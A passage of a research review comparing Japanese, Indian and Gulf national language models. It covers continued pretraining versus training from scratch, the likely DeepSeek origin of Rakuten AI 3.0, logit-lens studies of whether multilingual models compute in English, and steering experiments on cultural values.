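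*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a review of published results, lists tests of language, user preference and cultural knowledge for the Sarvam and BharatGen models, and notes that different developers rarely use the same tests. No published study appears to have compared the answers of Sarvam-30B, Sarvam-105B, BharatGen's models or Chariot-1 with what Indians say in surveys. These models have no foreign base model, so they would have to be compared with leading foreign models instead. Sarvam has released the parameters of both its new models, so anyone with the hardware could ask them the same 94 questions.

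## Japan: adapting a foreign model or training from scratch

Almost all the evidence from India concerns models adapted from foreign ones, so it cannot show whether training from scratch gives better results. Japan allows a better comparison because, since 2023, researchers and companies there have built models both ways and given them the same tests. Most of these tests measure knowledge and skill. There is much less evidence on values, and it covers only one of the two approaches.

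### The projects and who pays for them

LLM-jp is the main public project that trains models from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) runs it as an open research community, with support from the education ministry. It had more than 2,600 participants in March 2026. Preferred Networks, a company in Tokyo, also trained its PLaMo-13b model from scratch.

Swallow is the main Japanese project built on foreign models. Laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo develop it with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), whose computing service, ABCI, both Swallow and LLM-jp have used. The aim is a general-purpose model that knows a lot about Japan and is also strong in mathematics, coding and reasoning, according to slides by Okazaki, one of the project's leaders (*継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, on building reasoning models through continued pretraining).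 The first Swallow models, from December 2023, started from Meta's Llama 2. Some of the February 2026 versions start from Alibaba's Qwen3 (Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, *Qwen3 Swallow*, 2026) and others from OpenAI's open-weight models (Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, *GPT-OSS Swallow*, 2026).

Japan has put public money into both adapting foreign models and training from scratch, whereas South Korea made training from scratch a condition of its national contest. Japan's economy ministry (METI) and its funding agency NEDO promote company projects through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC).

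A much larger programme began in 2026. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reported that on 30 June METI selected a group including SoftBank to receive up to 1 trillion yen. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, put the first year's share at 387.3 billion yen and said the rest of the five-year funding depends on progress. In July the group's company, Noetra, began full-scale work on a multimodal model, which handles other kinds of data as well as text. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*, reported that Noetra plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. MPost's *SoftBank Group, NEC Corporation, Honda Motor And Sony Group Form Joint Venture* said that Preferred Networks was likely to join later.

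The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* describes a plan to build a model of about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade to control robots and machinery. Its backers want to depend less on American and Chinese models and to keep industrial data off foreign servers. The plan has little to do with culture, and claims about Japanese culture come mainly from individual companies, such as Rakuten.

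### How continued pretraining works

In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the first Swallow models from the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2.

The team first expanded the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a language model uses to read text. Llama 2's list of 32,000 tokens included so little Japanese that the model had to read 猫, the character for "cat", as three separate bytes, none of which means anything alone. The team added 11,176 Japanese characters and parts of words. The model represents each token as a row of numbers, and the team set each new row to the average of the rows for the pieces into which Llama 2 would have split that token. The longer list made generating Japanese up to 78 per cent more efficient. Models with the new tokens did about as well on most tests as those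 without them, but their summaries were 5 to 15 per cent worse.

For training text, the team extracted and filtered Japanese pages from an archive of 63.4 billion web pages, leaving about 173 million. From these, Wikipedia and some English sources, they drew about 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent Japanese and 10 per cent English. They included English because a model trained only on new material tends to lose skills it already has. The usual safeguard is to repeat some of the original training data, but Llama 2's was unavailable, so the team used public English web pages and scientific papers instead. In a short trial on 20 billion tokens, the 90:10 mixture did slightly better than an even split, but the team judged the trial only on Japanese tests.

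Forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Too high a rate overwrites the model's old skills, while too low a rate means it learns little from the new text. The Swallow team raised the rate gradually over the first 1,000 of roughly 24,000 updates, to a peak of 0.0001 for the two smaller models and 0.00005 for the largest. The rate then fell along a smooth curve to a thirtieth of its peak.

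The training added much knowledge about Japan. On NIILC, a set of encyclopaedia questions in Japanese, the smallest model's score rose from 34.1 to 59.7 out of 100, higher than the 52.6 scored by the original Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which is ten times its size. Average scores improved most in the first 20 billion tokens but were still rising at 100 billion.

The models lost earlier skills despite the English text. The smallest model's score on English trivia questions fell from 62.7 to 48.4, and the largest model's fell from 82.4 to 77.6. The models got better at school mathematics in Japanese but worse at it in English. All three also got worse at translating Japanese into English. In a separate experiment, the team mixed in pairs of translated sentences, which improved translation in both directions but had no consistent effect on other tasks.

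### What each route costs

A common rule of thumb for the computing that a training run needs is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. PLaMo-13b has 13 billion parameters and learned from 1.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 13 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Fujii and colleagues give 9.4 × 10²¹ for Swallow's 13-billion-parameter model, about a twelfth as much.

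At the reported processor speeds, the Swallow run would take about 12 days without interruptions on 64 Nvidia A100 processors. A run the size of PLaMo-13b's would take nearly five months on the same machines.

The table compares the models of this size. All the computing figures except Swallow's are estimates from the formula. Fujii and colleagues measured the scores in the last two columns.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations (× 10²¹) | Japanese encyclopaedia questions (NIILC) | Average of eight Japanese tests |
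|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, the base | 2 trillion | 156 | 41.7 | 39.6 |
| Swallow-13b, continued from it | 0.1 trillion more | 9.4 more | 64.0 | 46.3 |
| PLaMo-13b, from scratch | 1.5 trillion | 117 | 41.4 | 29.2 |
| LLM-jp-13b v1.0, from scratch | 0.3 trillion | 23 | 38.6 | 28.9 |

Swallow won easily and used much less Japanese money. But Meta had already spent more on the base model than Preferred Networks spent on all of PLaMo-13b, so the comparison does not show that continued pretraining is better for a given total amount of computing. Much of the gap in the averages also comes from one five-option common-sense test, on which Swallow-13b scored 78.4. PLaMo-13b scored 22.7 and LLM-jp 22.6, barely above the 20 expected from guessing. On JEMHopQA, another set of Japanese knowledge questions, PLaMo-13b scored slightly higher than Swallow-13b, 51.9 to 50.6.

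The choice of base model also matters. Nekomata-14b, a Japanese model built on Alibaba's Qwen-14B, averaged 51.5 on the eight tests. Qwen-14B itself scored 32.2 on the encyclopaedia questions, lower than Llama 2, but was much better at arithmetic and common sense. A developer can add knowledge of Japan fairly cheaply, so it makes sense to start from the base with the best general skills, wherever it comes from.

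Developers who train from scratch may still use mostly English text. PLaMo-13b's training data was 88 per cent English, with 1.32 trillion tokens of English and 180 billion of Japanese.

### Which abilities need Japanese text

Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, asked which skills a model gets from Japanese text and which it would have anyway. They gave 19 tests in Japanese and English to 35 models: 15 Japanese models made by further training a foreign one, 5 Japanese models trained from scratch, and 15 foreign models. They tested only base models, to exclude the effects of instruction tuning. Several of the researchers also develop Swallow.

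Many skills carried over between English and Japanese. Models that did well on an English test of academic subjects also did well on its Japanese translation (a correlation of 0.91), and the correlations were even higher for school mathematics (0.94) and programming (0.98). But scores on NIILC, a set of encyclopaedia questions about Japan, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

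To find what lay behind these patterns, the researchers used principal component analysis, which reduces many overlapping scores to a few underlying dimensions. After putting the scores on a common scale, the method finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. The first combination gave nearly every test a similar weight and accounted for 65.2 per cent of the variation, so the researchers interpreted it as general ability. The second, which they called Japanese ability, accounted for 15.4 per cent and drew mainly on NIILC, JEMHopQA and translation from English into Japanese.

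They then compared each dimension with the computing that had gone into each language. For a language *l*, they defined the budget as

N × D_l

where N is again the number of parameters and D_l is the number of training tokens in that language. General ability rose with the logarithm of the English budget (a correlation of 0.92) and of the total budget (0.94). Japanese ability rose with the logarithm of the Japanese budget (0.78) but had little to do with the English budget (0.16) or the total (0.19).

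This explains why continued pretraining is so efficient. The researchers estimate that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 15 billion of them Japanese. Swallow's version added 100 billion tokens, which increased the total by less than 1 per cent and the Japanese part almost eightfold. But because the relationship is logarithmic, each further gain requires more additional data than the last.

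The researchers conclude that general ability rises with the amount of English training text in particular. The figures do not quite establish this, because English makes up most of the total in many of these models, and a large amount of text in any well-documented language might have the same effect. The token counts are also partly guesses. Where a developer had not published the share of Japanese, the researchers assumed half for models trained from scratch. They counted all of Swallow's additional text as Japanese, although a tenth of it was English. Errors of this size matter little on a logarithmic scale. Many of the adapted models share the same few base models, so they are not independent cases, but the same dimensions appeared when the researchers left out all fifteen adapted models.

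In this group, the models trained from scratch scored consistently lower than the adapted ones. Saito and colleagues suggest this was because they were small and their developers had smaller training budgets. None had more than 13 billion parameters, while several adapted models had 70 billion.

In this study, "Japanese ability" means factual knowledge and translation. The researchers left out tests of safety and bias, arguing that developers should deal with these after pretraining. However, their ethics statement warns that local models are likely to absorb the prejudices in local text and may reinforce them. If so, pretraining on Japanese text affects more than knowledge, though the study did not measure this.

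### The 2026 models

The newest models trained from scratch have largely closed the gap with foreign models of similar size. In April 2026, LLM-jp released two LLM-jp-4 models, a standard one with 8.6 billion parameters and a larger one that uses only 3.8 billion of its 32 billion parameters at a time. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* reports that they scored 7.54 and 7.82 out of 10 on a test of conversation in Japanese, compared with 7.14 for Qwen3-8B, 7.33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 7.29 for GPT-4o. On a broader set of tests, both LLM-jp-4 models did about as well in Japanese as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

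GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it in 2026 is a modest achievement. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, so they reflect an American model's standard for a good answer in Japanese. NII's announcement also includes no comparison with Qwen3 Swallow, the adapted model of the same size. In February, before LLM-jp-4 came out, the Swallow developers claimed the best results on Japanese tasks among open models of comparable or smaller size.

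The amount of computation has risen a great deal. The smaller LLM-jp-4 was trained on about 11.7 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. That is about 120 times as many as the additional training of the smallest original Swallow. By August 2026, LLM-jp's release list, *リリース*, included updated 4.1 versions and a model with 33 billion parameters, and NII planned another with 332 billion for the fiscal year.

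Like PLaMo-13b, LLM-jp-4 drew on a mostly English collection of text. The collection contained 17.8 trillion tokens of English (about 91 per cent) and 0.7 trillion of Japanese (less than 4 per cent). Chae and colleagues give a similar English share for GPT-3 and Llama 3. The team trained on only part of the collection and adjusted how often it drew on each source, so the Japanese share of the text used for training may be higher. Public institutions helped with the Japanese part. The National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics provided a web corpus, and the National Diet Library supplied a list of web addresses. The collection also includes government and parliamentary documents.

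### Whether Rakuten AI 3.0 comes from DeepSeek

Rakuten, an online retail company, presented its largest model as Japanese in origin and character. In December 2025, it introduced Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as part of GENIAC and as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2025). When it released the parameters in March 2026, it claimed that the model has "a superior grasp of Japanese language and culture" (Rakuten, 2026). Its AI site says that building models internally ensures that they suit the nuances of the language and culture.

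Rakuten described the model's origin only as "leveraging the best from the open source community". Users soon noticed that a configuration file published with the model listed its type as "deepseek_v3", after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Taiwanese technology site kocpc reported that the number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also matched DeepSeek-V3. So does the total of 671 billion parameters on Rakuten's model card. According to Coinlive, another news site, Rakuten had not disclosed the underlying model.

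The file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but this doesn't establish that it used DeepSeek's parameters, because a developer can copy a design and train the parameters from random numbers. LLM-jp did this with the larger LLM-jp-4 model, which has the architecture of Qwen3. But training 671 billion parameters from scratch would be extremely expensive, and a company that had paid for it would be unlikely to credit the result to the open-source community. Rakuten had also built on a foreign model before. NVIDIA's catalogue describes the earlier RakutenAI-7B as based on Mistral-7B, with a vocabulary extended from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens. Rakuten AI 3.0 is therefore very likely an adaptation of DeepSeek-V3, but comparing the two models' parameters would provide stronger evidence.

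kocpc goes further and calls the model a repackaged DeepSeek-V3. That is harder to support, since Rakuten says it used its own Japanese and English data, and the size of a model reveals nothing about how much its parameters changed. The site also reported a dispute over whether Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's licence, which is a separate matter from what the model learned.

If Rakuten AI 3.0 is derived from DeepSeek-V3, a programme for domestic AI helped pay for an adaptation of a Chinese model. Coinlive mentions that Rakuten AI 3.0 beat GPT-4o on several Japanese tests, but this isn't enough to determine what Rakuten's own training contributed, which would require a comparison with DeepSeek-V3 on the same questions.

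### A test of Japanese moral judgements

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B with the Swallow model built from it on the Japanese Commonsense Morality benchmark. The benchmark has 3,992 short scenarios from daily life in Japan with true-or-false answers. Qwen3-8B gave the expected answer in 70.8 per cent of cases and Swallow in 88.3 per cent.

Swallow's better Japanese might explain part of this gain. But on a similar test that Jinnai used, based on the moral judgements of people in the United States, Canada and Britain and machine-translated into Japanese, Swallow's advantage was only 3 points (75.9 per cent against 72.9). The difference suggests that Swallow learned something specific to Japan, because getting better at reading Japanese or at moral questions in general should have improved both scores by a similar amount.

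Swallow's result is much better than that of Sarvam-M, another adapted model, on Indian etiquette, perhaps because Swallow was trained on a large amount of text written by local people. But the tests differ, and Jinnai compared finished assistants. Swallow had gone through its own instruction tuning and further training, so the gain may not come from continued pretraining alone. The benchmark has also been public since 2023, so some of its answers may have been in the training text.

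The test also does not measure how closely a model's values match those of the Japanese population. Each scenario has one correct answer, whereas a survey records how much people disagree.

Jinnai, who works at the Japanese company CyberAgent, mainly wanted to know whether a model could reason in Japanese before answering. The earlier Japanese training made a large difference to this. When he rewarded both models for reasoning in Japanese, the Swallow model did so every time after a few hundred updates, while Qwen3-8B still reasoned in English after 15,000, with Japanese characters in only 6 of 192 samples.

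Reasoning in Japanese did not make the judgements more Japanese, however. The new model, CAT-Thinking, scored 86.7 per cent on the Japanese morality test, slightly below the Swallow model it came from. On Jubaku, a test of cultural bias, the score fell from 97.9 to 85.8 per cent, below even Qwen3-8B's 92.9. Jinnai thinks the model probably lost some of its social judgement because the additional training was mostly in mathematics, coding and logic.

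CAT-Thinking also began 84.8 per cent of its reasoning with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai treats this as a by-product of the reward training. The question appeared in every answer on one mathematics test but in only 31 per cent of answers on a programming test, which would be strange for a cultural trait such as Japanese deference.

Jinnai tested no model trained from scratch, and neither Fujii and colleagues nor Saito and colleagues asked about values. Their results therefore give no reason to think that a Japanese model trained from scratch has more Japanese values than an adapted one. LLM-jp-4 also learned how to answer from examples its developers synthesised. NII's Japanese summary of the project, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, describes 5.4 billion tokens of such examples, made from about 1.3 million instructions, and some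 150,000 examples for preference tuning. Kiyomaru and a co-author caution in the model card, *llm-jp-4-8b-thinking*, that the models "have not been tuned to ensure outputs align with human intent and safety considerations".

LLM-jp publishes its training text, which is an advantage for studying values. If LLM-jp-4 leaned towards American or Japanese opinion on some question, researchers could search that text for the source. With the original Swallow, they could search only the Japanese text added to Llama 2, because Llama 2's training data is unavailable.

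## Experiments on whether multilingual models compute in English

The Indian and Japanese tests compared models' answers. Other researchers have examined how models compute their answers, in some cases using the Japanese models Swallow and LLM-jp. Many people suspect that a model trained mostly on English translates every question into English, works out an answer in English and translates it back. If so, a national model built on an American base could write fluent Japanese or Hindi while still working out its answers in English, perhaps from an American point of view.

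### How the logit lens works

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, drawing on the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's state with a stored list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

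P(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ exp(u_s · h)

where h is the hidden state, u_t is the stored list for token t, and the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

A hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step early, to a state from a middle layer. The result is the word the model would predict if it stopped there. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and called it the logit lens. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and a middle layer's state gave "flower" a score of 4, its Chinese translation 花 a score of 2 and "snow" a score of 0. The lens would show a probability of 87 per cent for "flower" and 12 per cent for 花. If later layers changed the score of "flower" to 2 and that of 花 to 5, the probability of 花 would rise to 95 per cent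 and the model would write it.

A model's latent language is the language whose words its middle layers come closest to predicting. It can differ from the language of the model's input or output.

### One word's path through Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, first used the lens to look for a latent language. They tested Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, followed by a fifth French word, *fleur*, and an opening quotation mark. The only sensible continuation is 花 ("flower"). They picked Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly at every layer.

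In the smallest Llama 2, the middle layers gave "flower" for this prompt and the last layer gave 花. Translation prompts like this one showed three phases in the largest version, which has 80 layers:

- In layers 1 to 40, the lens shows nothing meaningful. The probability is spread almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens.
- In layers 41 to 70, a few candidates hold most of the probability, and the English word leads.
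- In layers 71 to 80, the probability moves to the Chinese word.

The same pattern appeared when the model had to supply a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something people use to play soccer and basketball. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is part of the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words and 13 per cent of the Russian ones, and the pattern seemed weaker for languages with tokens of their own.

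The researchers also measured how closely Llama 2's hidden states matched the stored lists of numbers for output words, and found only a weak match until about layer 70. Much of what a middle state holds therefore has no direct bearing on the next word in any language. They propose that the middle layers work with "concepts that are biased toward English", in a shared concept space that lies nearer to English than to other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates into English, and they leave open whether the bias affects what it tells its users.

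### Swallow and LLM-jp under the lens

If the training text determines the latent language, a model trained on more Japanese should show more Japanese in its middle layers. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this on three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Swallow, which was adapted from it, and a version of LLM-jp trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. They used the same three tasks, with 166 sets of matching words in Japanese, English, French and Chinese. Many of the words need more than one token, so they multiplied the probabilities of each word's successive tokens.

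When the models had to produce Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers favored English words, while Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both Japanese and English words. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the model repeated or filled in Japanese words.

LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when the model was producing Chinese, and English when it was producing French. Swallow used both Japanese and English in these cases, but favoured English. A national model can therefore have two latent languages and favour whichever is closer to the language it is producing.

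The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text, because the models also have different vocabularies, and Llama 2's contains very little Japanese. A word split into several tokens gets a lower score because the researcher multiplies the tokens' probabilities, so some of the missing Japanese in Llama 2 may be due to its vocabulary rather than its training text.

Zhong and colleagues also asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama 2's last layers gave the correct answer, April, but its middle layers produced "nine", which the researchers took to mean September, when American schools usually start. In Swallow, "nine" appeared at only one layer, and in LLM-jp at none. This is the most striking example in the paper, but it concerns a fact rather than a value. LLM-jp's early layers also produced wrong numbers, including eight and one, which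 the researchers dismissed as noise. Without many more questions of this kind, it is hard to be sure that Llama 2's "nine" was not noise too.

### Larger models and direct interventions

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, which is closer to ordinary use than single words in fixed prompts. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the layers before the output. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but small grammatical words did not. Nouns and verbs generally passed through English more often than other words. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71 per cent for Google's Gemma 2, 69 per cent for Mixtral, 55 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 41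 per cent for Aya, which its developers trained on 23 languages.

Researchers can only observe a model with the lens, so Schut and colleagues also intervened using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a hidden state to push the output in some direction. For example, subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love" gives a vector that should make a model write about love. Schut and colleagues tried to make the models mention a chosen topic in each language, and vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They conclude that the models make key decisions in a space shaped by English, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues made. But English sentences may simply yield cleaner vectors in a model that has read far more English, which would also explain the result.

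Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the choice of language from the content. They found passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then used activation patching to copy the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in a state from a good run on a different passage.

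The main model was the 34-layer version of Gemma 3. When the good run translated into English and the bad run did not, copying the layer 16 state from the good run into the bad run sharply increased the output's match with the English translation. Depending on the language pair, 68 to 94 per cent of outputs ended up in English. A state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the copied state at that layer supplied the choice of English but no measurable information about the passage.

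Content first transferred one layer later. On reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, copying the state at layer 16 led to correct answers 22 per cent of the time, and copying it at layer 17 did so 71 per cent of the time. Copying states from unrelated questions never gave results much better than chance. Switches between specific languages other than English took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, though at different depths.

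These results, which do not depend on the logit lens alone, support the idea that recent models default to English. They also show that the signal for English can be transferred from one run to another without the content. This weakens the view that a model must think in English before it can express a thought in another language.

### Whether the lens misreads the middle layers

The logit lens applies a step designed for the last layer to states from much earlier layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with two other methods on the same hidden states. The tuned lens first learns to convert each layer's state into the one expected at the last layer. The other method learns where the states for each language usually lie and finds which group a new state is closest to, without using output words.

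The methods produced different results on exam-style questions in languages other than English. The plain lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the grouping method gave more weight to the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 and Apertus through training, and the plain lens and the grouping method seldom indicated the same language at any stage.

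Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking the true latent language, because there is no independent record of it. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, so it can hide intermediate processing in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The grouping method can place a state near French examples when the nearest output word is English.

Still, bias in the method cannot fully explain the results, because the models differ under the same method. With the plain lens on translation prompts, Llama 2 kept more English in its middle layers than Aya did, and Aya kept more than the even more multilingual Apertus. The grouping method also put some of Llama 2's states closest to English. The ranking of models is therefore better supported than any figure for how much English a model uses. All these methods need access to a model's parameters, so they reveal little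 about closed commercial systems.

### From English words to the values of English-speaking countries

The argument that computing in English gives a model foreign values depends on three claims. The first is that the model's middle layers represent ideas in something close to English. The second is that these representations carry the associations the ideas have in English text, including the moral and political views of English-speaking societies. The third is that the model answers from those views whatever language it writes in.

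There is good evidence that the middle layers of models trained mostly on English lie closer to English than to other languages. The evidence is weaker for models trained on large amounts of local text, and Zhong and colleagues' results for LLM-jp partly contradict this pattern.

Some associations do seem to come from English text. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The first answer may have nothing to do with the latent language, because a model trained on far more text about orange pumpkins than green ones could give it even if its middle layers showed no English. The mix of training text can cause both the English-like states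 and the American answers without either causing the other.

The inference from English-like hidden states to values is the weakest step. A hidden state close to the English word "divorce" may represent the concept without representing a view on whether divorce is acceptable. English also has no single set of values attached to it, since Nigerians and Indians write in it too, and Americans disagree with one another. Even the American default that Eriksson and colleagues found in models did not closely match Americans' own answers.

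Values and latent language may also change separately. Bayazit and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found only small differences in latent language, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's political answers. This evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and training data. But if latent language hardly changes during training that shifts a model's opinions, it would be a poor way to predict the opinions of the finished assistant.

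Jinnai applied the lens to the first word of the reasoning in three models: Qwen3-8B, the Swallow model built from it, and his own CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so he could measure only English against everything else. On a set of science questions in English, Qwen3-8B shifted towards English at an earlier layer than the other two. CAT-Thinking and Swallow were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking did not. The words themselves seemed mostly Japanese in CAT-Thinking from the early layers on, while the other two models showed a lot of Chinese. Yet CAT-Thinking scored slightly lower on the Japanese morality test, so more Japanese inside a model need not bring better Japanese judgement.

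### Changing cultural answers from the inside

Stronger evidence would come from changing a model's internal states and seeing whether its cultural answers change. Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Gemma 2. Each question, such as which of two names is more common "here", offered a local answer and an American one. They made a steering vector for each country from the difference in internal states between prompts that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" and the same prompts without it. They also tested each country with the average of the other countries' vectors. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

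| Country | Language of the prompt as the only clue | Vector averaged from other countries | Country's own vector | Country stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| France | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Russia | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Turkey | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Adding a country's vector changed the answers even though the prompt stayed the same, so the internal state was one cause of the local answer. Subtracting the vector pushed answers towards the American option. Naming the country in the prompt worked better than steering with the vector, but it also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering largely avoided this, although the judgements about stereotypes came from another language model.

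The vectors also indicate that models represent a culture, such as Turkish culture, partly separately from its language. Vectors made entirely from English prompts worked in the other languages, while vectors made from the difference between a prompt and its English translation worked less well. However, *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models store cultural information in components that overlap with those for particular languages.

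Gemma 2 already contained much of the local knowledge it failed to use. Similarly, *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) identifies internal features linked to particular cultures and reports that strengthening them made the output substantially more local. A foreign base model may therefore already contain some of what a national model's developer adds through training. However, these experiments mostly concern names, cities and customs, and a model can know these without sharing the values of the people who live there.

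In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly steered twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. These twelve are also the Chinese state's official "core socialist values". For each value, the researchers had DeepSeek's model write dilemmas on topics from the *People's Daily* newspaper, with one option that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it. Graduate students checked the dilemmas. The researchers then took the average difference between a model's hidden states for the two kinds of option and added it to the hidden states at the layers where the difference was largest.

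This raised the models' agreement with the value-upholding options by 5.87 points on average, with gains in every reported combination of four models and four languages. The largest gain, almost 20 points, was for Mistral's model in Chinese, which started unusually low at 63.6. Vectors derived from Chinese text also worked in the five other languages the researchers tried, so the direction that changed the answers was not specific to Chinese.

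The experiment shows that internal states can change answers to value questions, but it provides less evidence about whether a model's values are Chinese or American. Before any steering, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 87.5 in Chinese and 88.5 in English, almost the same as the larger of two Chinese Qwen models, which scored 89.0 in both languages. The rejected option in each dilemma puts short-term or personal gain ahead of the value, and few Americans would defend that either. The researchers also did not compare the answers with a survey of Chinese people.

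*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such surveys because it steers models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. It found the axes entangled inside the models, which limits how far a developer can shift one without affecting the other. For example, making a model more traditional about religion might also change its answers on personal freedom.

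None of these experiments changed a model's latent language and then measured its values, although the tools exist. Zhong and colleagues averaged the difference between Swallow's states at layers 26 and 40 for 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average to the state at layer 26 changed the leading words from English to Japanese. A researcher could apply a similar shift early enough to affect the answer, ask the model survey questions with the wording unchanged, and compare its answers with Japanese opinion. If the shift moved the answers closer to Japanese opinion, and an equally large shift in a random direction did not, that would be direct evidence that the latent language influences a model's values.

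## The Gulf states: Arabic models taught with translated and machine-written examples

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all have their own Arabic language models. Some were pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of Arabic, so they are a better test of the effect of local text than India's Sarvam-M. But their developers turned them into assistants partly by using examples translated from English or written by other language models.

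### The four families of models

Jais, named after the highest mountain in the UAE, is developed by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company Inception and the American chip maker Cerebras. The current version, Jais 2, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The technical report *Jais 2* (2026) states that both models were trained from scratch, "in the Arab world for the Arab world", and that they reflect the social, moral and poetic nuances of Arabic. About 28 per cent of the main pretraining mixture was Arabic (624 billion tokens) and 40 per cent was general web text, chiefly English. Most of the rest was mathematics and code. By comparison, less than 4 per cent of the collection used to train Japan's LLM-jp-4 was Japanese.

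The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models. They include Falcon-H1-Arabic, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters.

ALLaM comes from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) describe expanding a model's vocabulary and training it on a mixture of Arabic and English, much as the Swallow team did with Japanese. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), some versions started from Meta's Llama 2 and others from scratch, and more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile the training data.

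Fanar, Arabic for "lighthouse", comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first generation to support what *Fanar* (2025) calls "sovereign AI technology development". The institute trained one of that generation's two language models, Fanar Star (7 billion parameters), from scratch and built the other, Fanar Prime (9 billion), on Google's Gemma 2. For the second generation, it built Fanar-27B on Google's Gemma 3 instead of training from scratch. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fanar 2.0* that training a new model of 27 billion parameters would have needed between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, far more than they could run. They still promise "alignment with national values", which they attribute to having built and run every component themselves.

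The Fanar team continued Gemma's pretraining in three separate runs. The first used selected Arabic and English text and code, and the second added educational web pages. The third consisted largely of English pages alongside Arabic translations from the institute's own system. The team then averaged the parameters of the three resulting models:

θ = 0.6 θ₁ + 0.2 θ₂ + 0.2 θ₃

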